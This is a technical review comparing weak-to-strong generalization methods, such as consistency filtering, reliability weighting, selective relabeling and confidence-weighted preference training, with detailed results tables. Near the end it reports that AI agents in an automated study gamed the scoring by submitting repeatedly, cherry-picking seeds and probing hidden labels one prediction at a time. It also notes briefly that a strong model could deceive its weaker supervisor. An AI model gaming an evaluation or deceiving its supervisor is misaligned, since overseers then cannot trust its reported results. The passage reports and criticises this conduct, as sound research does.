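A 30% threshold requires only three matching answers out of ten, which should exclude few GSM8K questions when the supervisor gets three quarters of them right. Yet it already gives the Llama 3 student about four fifths of the improvement from the naive result to the best filtered one. Much of the gain on GSM8K therefore probably comes from other steps, such as taking the majority answer and discarding responses with no valid answer or no reasoning. This makes the lack of a majority-vote control in Guo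 and Yang's experiments more serious. On MATH, however, the Llama 3 student gains nothing at 30% and 7.2 points at 70%, so the filter itself seems to matter there.

On GSM8K, the second stage improved on the first stage alone for all 16 combinations of first- and second-stage thresholds that Shi and colleagues report for Llama 3. On MATH, it did so for only 4 of 15, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The relabeled answers also need their own filter. In one GSM8K comparison, adding the student's consistent answers raised the score from 80.07% after the first stage to 81.50%, while adding all its answers lowered it to 78.84%.

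Gains outside mathematics were small. For these tests, Shi and colleagues measured confidence from the model's output scores instead of repeated answers. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on the justice part of ETHICS, naive training gave 77.5%, already well above the supervisor's 71.3%, and the best final result was 78.2%. Guo and Yang used a different part of ETHICS, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that a poor baseline explains much of their large gains.

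### Losing the hard questions

In Shi and colleagues' data, raising the consistency threshold kept improving label accuracy, but the student's accuracy eventually fell. When trained only on unanimous labels, the Llama 3 student scored 22.6% on MATH, below even its supervisor's 23.8%.

Their explanation is that a supervisor is most consistent on easy questions. MATH grades its problems from 1 to 5, and the average grade fell from 3.48 in the full training set to 2.66 when they kept only questions with unanimous answers. The share of counting and probability questions also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%. The student then gets little practice on the kinds of problem its supervisor finds hard, where a stronger model has most to add.

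Stricter thresholds also leave fewer questions in total, and Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison with the number held fixed. OpenAI held it fixed in experiments on a group of language tasks, training models on correct labels only and varying how hard the questions could be. Accuracy generally rose as harder questions were included, so leaving them out can reduce accuracy even when the training set is the same size and contains no errors. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

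The harm from losing hard questions seems to depend on the student. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' difficulty-matched chess test, the easier random puzzles helped students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 and 14 billion. If this holds more widely, losing hard questions will matter most when the student is far more capable than its supervisor, which is the case weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for.

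The best threshold also varies with the supervisor. DeepSeek 7B Chat solves only 11.4% of the MATH test problems, and its student did best at the loosest threshold reported, 30%. At thresholds of 60% and above, the student did worse than with no filter. Finding the best threshold requires a set of correct labels, and Shi and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work. Guo and Yang's median rule limits the harm from strict filtering, since it keeps at least half the questions however inconsistent the supervisor is. Guo and Yang tested no other threshold and did not examine which questions the filter removed.

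### Using the student's answer instead

Shi and colleagues use the student's answers only after a first round of training, and only where the supervisor was unsure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from Alibaba, uses the student's own answer to any question the student probably knows, even if the supervisor is confident. This can correct the supervisor's consistent mistakes, which uncertainty filtering can't detect, as long as the student doesn't share them.

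The method keeps every question but revises the weak labels. It trains a classifier on top of the student to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. The classifier learns from the student's right and wrong answers on ARC, a collection of school science questions with known answers. On the new task, if the predicted chance of success is above 0.8, the student's answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the label is 0.9 times the weak label plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels of similar questions in the same batch, with the most similar questions counting most.

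Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions turned into yes/no form. The supervisor scored 83.8%, and the ceiling was 93.4%. Qwen-14B scored 88.1% with naive training, 89.5% with OpenAI's confidence loss and 90.6% with the selective method. Shi and colleagues tested the same pair of models on SciQ, and their two stages raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.7%.

The selective method has an advantage in this comparison because it also trains the student on correct information from ARC. When the researchers trained the classifier alongside the student but ignored its decisions, accuracy on SciQ still reached 89.98%, achieving three quarters of the total gain. The same control achieved only about a third of the gain on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset, so choosing between the two models' labels mattered more there.

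The classifier's reliability on unfamiliar tasks is doubtful. The researchers measured how well it separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Trained on ARC, it scored 89 on SciQ and about 80 on two reading comprehension datasets, but only 64 on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 48, no better than chance. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 69 on those problems.

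A student that overrules its supervisor on a science question may know more than the supervisor. In alignment, where the label is meant to convey what people want, the student's confidence in its own answer is much weaker evidence that the supervisor is wrong. The researchers also warn that the classifier may not be robust if a strong model deceives its weaker supervisor.

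## Keeping every label and weighting it by reliability

In reliability re-weighting, Guo and Yang keep every question and every answer, but make the less common answers count for less. They score each answer by its share of the N answers to the question:

score = exp(share / T) / (sum of exp(share / T) over the distinct answers)

T, called the temperature, is 0.2 in their experiments. The ordinary training loss measures how improbable the student finds the text it is meant to reproduce. Guo and Yang multiply each answer's loss by its score and average the results:

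loss for a question = (1/N) × Σ score × ordinary loss

With five answers, dividing a share by 0.2 gives the number of votes, so each extra vote multiplies an answer's weight by e, or about 2.72. Suppose the supervisor answers 10% four times and 5% once. Since exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(1) is 2.7, the score for 10% is 54.6/57.3 = 0.95 and the score for 5% is 2.7/57.3 = 0.05.

| Split of five answers | Score of each distinct answer | Average weight of the question |
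|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 3–2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.48, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.30 |
| All differ | 0.20 each | 0.20 |

The last column averages the scores over all five answers. This average falls as the answers disagree more, so the rule also acts as a soft filter on whole questions. A question with five different answers counts a fifth as much as a unanimous one. But if the supervisor gives the same wrong answer all five times, that answer still gets full weight.

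The temperature controls how strongly the rule favors the most common answer. In a three-to-two split at T = 0.2, the majority answer gets 80% of the question's weight, compared with 60% under the uncertainty filter if the question passes. As T approaches zero, the majority answer gets all the weight, and the method becomes close to majority voting. Guo and Yang report no results for other temperatures.

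With only two versions of each ETHICS question, the scores could never favor one answer over another. Two matching answers would each get a weight of 1. Two conflicting answers would each get 0.5, so the student would train equally on both labels.

### How the weighted students performed

The table gives, in order, accuracy after naive training, after weighting with a sample the size of the original dataset, and after weighting with all the examples.

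| Supervisor → student | Hellaswag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.812 / 0.767 / 0.819 | 0.444 / 0.480 / 0.481 | 0.672 / 0.764 / 0.796 | 0.062 / 0.055 / 0.061 |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.842 / 0.834 / 0.859 | 0.509 / 0.516 / 0.507 | 0.734 / 0.753 / 0.808 | 0.059 / 0.072 / 0.071 |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.786 / 0.822 / 0.848 | 0.448 / 0.510 / 0.505 | 0.605 / 0.706 / 0.778 | 0.071 / 0.074 / 0.078 |
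| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.866 / 0.871 / 0.899 | 0.588 / 0.597 / 0.597 | 0.669 / 0.739 / 0.841 | 0.092 / 0.108 / 0.124 |

When trained on all the examples, the weighted student beats the naive one in 14 of the 16 cases. It loses narrowly in the other two. On GSM8K, Llama2-13B scores 0.061 against the naive student's 0.062, a difference of about one question, and on MMLU, Mistral-7B scores 0.507 against 0.509. The weighted student also beats its supervisor in 14 cases, all but the two ETHICS cases with Llama3-8B as the student. With the size-matched sample, weighting beats naive training in 13 cases.

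One of the strongest results is on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B supervises Llama3-8B. Weighting raises the student's accuracy from 0.092 to 0.124, or about 42 more correct answers out of 1,319. The sampling error of each score is around 11 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Filtering reaches only 0.105. The weighted student also scores slightly above its supervisor's 0.116, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

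In Guo and Yang's results, weighting exceeds the strong ceiling once, on Hellaswag with Mistral-7B as the supervisor (0.899 against 0.891), where the supervisor was already above the ceiling. They write that weighting often approaches or even exceeds the ceiling.

### Choosing between filtering and weighting

The next table shows how many percentage points each method adds to naive training, averaged over the four pairs of models.

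| Method | Hellaswag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, all examples | 3.6 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Weighting, all examples | 3.0 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Filtering, matched size | 1.4 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Weighting, matched size | −0.3 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

With all the examples, filtering and weighting perform almost equally well overall. When both use the same number of examples, filtering does better, mainly because of the results on ETHICS. Weighting may need the full set because a random sample can include a minority answer without the majority answers that would outweigh it.

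The exception is MMLU, where weighting beats filtering for all four pairs at matched size. The supervisors are much less accurate on MMLU than on the other two multiple-choice datasets, so a filter may remove more of the hard questions. Shi and colleagues found that removing hard questions could hurt the student in mathematics, but Guo and Yang didn't check whether this happened on MMLU.

The paper predicts that filtering will make training more stable because it leaves the loss unchanged, and warns that weighting may slow convergence. It doesn't report how the loss changed during training. Judging by final accuracy on the full set, weighting looks safer because its worst result is 0.2 points below naive training, while filtering's worst is 5.1 points below.

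Both methods need N answers from the supervisor for every question, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. Weighting also trains on all of these answers, about twice as many as a filter that keeps half the questions. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the repeated questioning because they score each label using the supervisor's activations from the same pass that produced it. Those scores could also serve as weights, but the researchers tested only filtering.

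Weighting does avoid the need to choose a cutoff. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a way to choose one using a small set of correct labels from the target task. For each possible cutoff, they measure the error rate among the n labels that pass and add a safety margin:

upper estimate of the error rate = measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the upper estimate. The chosen cutoff is the loosest one whose upper estimate is within a target. In one example, the target was at most 10% wrong labels. The chosen cutoff kept 16.1% of the labels in a separate pool, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

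### Weighting preferences by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, compared weighting with filtering on human preferences. Their supervisors were very small, with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters. They trained each supervisor on human comparisons, usually 30% of a dataset, to give every response a numerical score. The supervisor then scored the two responses in each remaining pair, and the one with the higher score became the preferred response. Each pair's weight in the student's training depended on the gap between the scores:

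weight = 2 × (σ(score difference) − 0.5)

The function σ converts the difference into a probability between 0.5 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. A pair has no effect if the supervisor has no preference, whereas under Guo and Yang's rule five different answers still keep a weight of 0.2 each. The supervisor also needs to judge each pair only once.

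Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the student's response after preference training above its response before. On Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, they compared weighting all the pairs with keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%. Weighting did best in all six comparisons and averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% and 67.5% for the two cutoffs. Its lead over the better cutoff ranged from 0.6 to 10.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller leads may be noise.

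The formula for the weights mattered nearly as much. With the Qwen models, the average fell from 72.7% to 69.4% when Afzali and colleagues used σ alone, which never gives a pair a weight below 0.5, and to 68.4% when they used the raw score difference, capped at 1. Guo and Yang tested only one formula, so a different one might change how weighting compares with filtering in their experiments.

Students trained with weighted labels beat students trained on the full set of human labels in seven of eight comparisons, even though the supervisors agreed with the human choices only about 65% of the time. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the students had different starting points, and a worse starting point is easier to improve on. Before preference training, Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned one group on the responses humans preferred and the other on the responses the supervisor preferred.

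They also compared their method with an earlier one that uses a weak model's preferences without weights. For the Qwen students on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, weighting led by 7.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 10.0 at 3 billion and 3.2 at 7 billion, but trailed by 0.8 at 14 billion. Part of the lead probably comes from better labels, because the earlier method trains its supervisor differently, and that supervisor agrees with human choices only about 55% of the time. The decline at larger sizes may be partly due to the measure, since a student that starts out stronger has less room to improve. If the decline is real, weighting helps least when the student is much stronger than its supervisor.

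### Weighting reasoning steps and supervisors

*DC-W2S* assesses the reliability of labels for single steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. The researchers train a 4-billion-parameter model to score each step, using labels from two kinds of weak supervisor. The first is a larger language model that judges the step under three prompts. The second is a group of smaller models that continue the reasoning from that step several times, and the step counts as correct if at least half of the continuations reach the known final answer. A majority vote sets the label.

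The researchers then sort the steps into four groups, based on whether the supervisors' agreement about the step itself is high or low, and whether their average agreement about the 20 most similar steps is high or low. Each step's label gets a weight of 1, which counts it fully in the loss, or 0, which leaves it out. The paper's theoretical analysis includes graded weights, but the researchers leave testing them to future work.

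In the test, the trained model chose the best of eight chains of reasoning about a type of cell absent from its training data. Training on every label gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.0%. Training only on steps with both kinds of consensus gave about the same score with 62% of the labels. Adding steps on which the supervisors disagreed, but whose neighbors had high agreement, improved the result, although training on those steps alone gave poor results.

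Even steps with neither kind of consensus sometimes helped when combined with the most reliable ones. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that some of these steps are hard rather than wrong. This is a reason to give such steps low weights instead of removing them, although a 0-or-1 rule can't be used to determine how low the weights should be.

Weights can also apply to whole supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), several weak models supervise one student, and training alternates between updating the student and updating each supervisor's weight. Training begins with a phase on easy examples because the student might otherwise give too much weight to the supervisor most like its own initial classifier.

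### Methods found by AI agents

The automated study by Wen and colleagues covered a much wider range of methods. In it, Claude agents raised the PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. The methods that the researchers had earlier tuned by hand included training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. Each agent began with a different loose suggestion, and according to Anthropic, one of these was to reweight the data.

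Several of the agents' methods use reliability in ways that Guo and Yang didn't try. In one, which had a PGR of 0.68, the student first makes two passes through the half of the labels on which the supervisor is most confident. It then makes three passes through all the labels at half the learning rate, so that the uncertain labels change it more gently.

Another method, from Wen and colleagues, has a PGR of 0.75 and keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's representations. It checks whether a simple classifier can predict a weak label from the student's internal activations, and whether examples with similar activations have the same label. It also favors moderately uncertain labels, ideally those the supervisor gives a probability of about 0.89. Wen and colleagues reason that the most confident labels may come from a shortcut and the least confident are mostly noise, but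 they don't report how much this preference contributed by itself. Guo and Yang's filter, by contrast, always favors the most consistent answers.

A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, infers corrected labels from a model of the supervisor's errors. Before any training, it asks the student about each pair in several wordings and in both orders. This is similar to Guo and Yang's repeated questioning, but applied to the student. The student's average preference is the first estimate of the right answer. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of pair and combines these error rates with the first estimate using Bayes' rule.

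For example, suppose the student gives the first response an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks the second. Suppose also that, on pairs like this, the supervisor picks the second response 70% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The probability that the first response is better is then:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The training label favors the first response, even though the supervisor chose the second. The student trains on such labels and produces new estimates, and the process repeats. This can correct a mistake that the supervisor makes consistently, if the student's first estimate is good enough.

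These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the task, but repeated selection on the same test data can inflate a score without cheating. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

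The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, mathematics and coding. Their second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. That method relies on the student's own predictions before training, which were much poorer on coding.

For the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, Wen and colleagues used the method that corrects labels. (Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the record.) The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.
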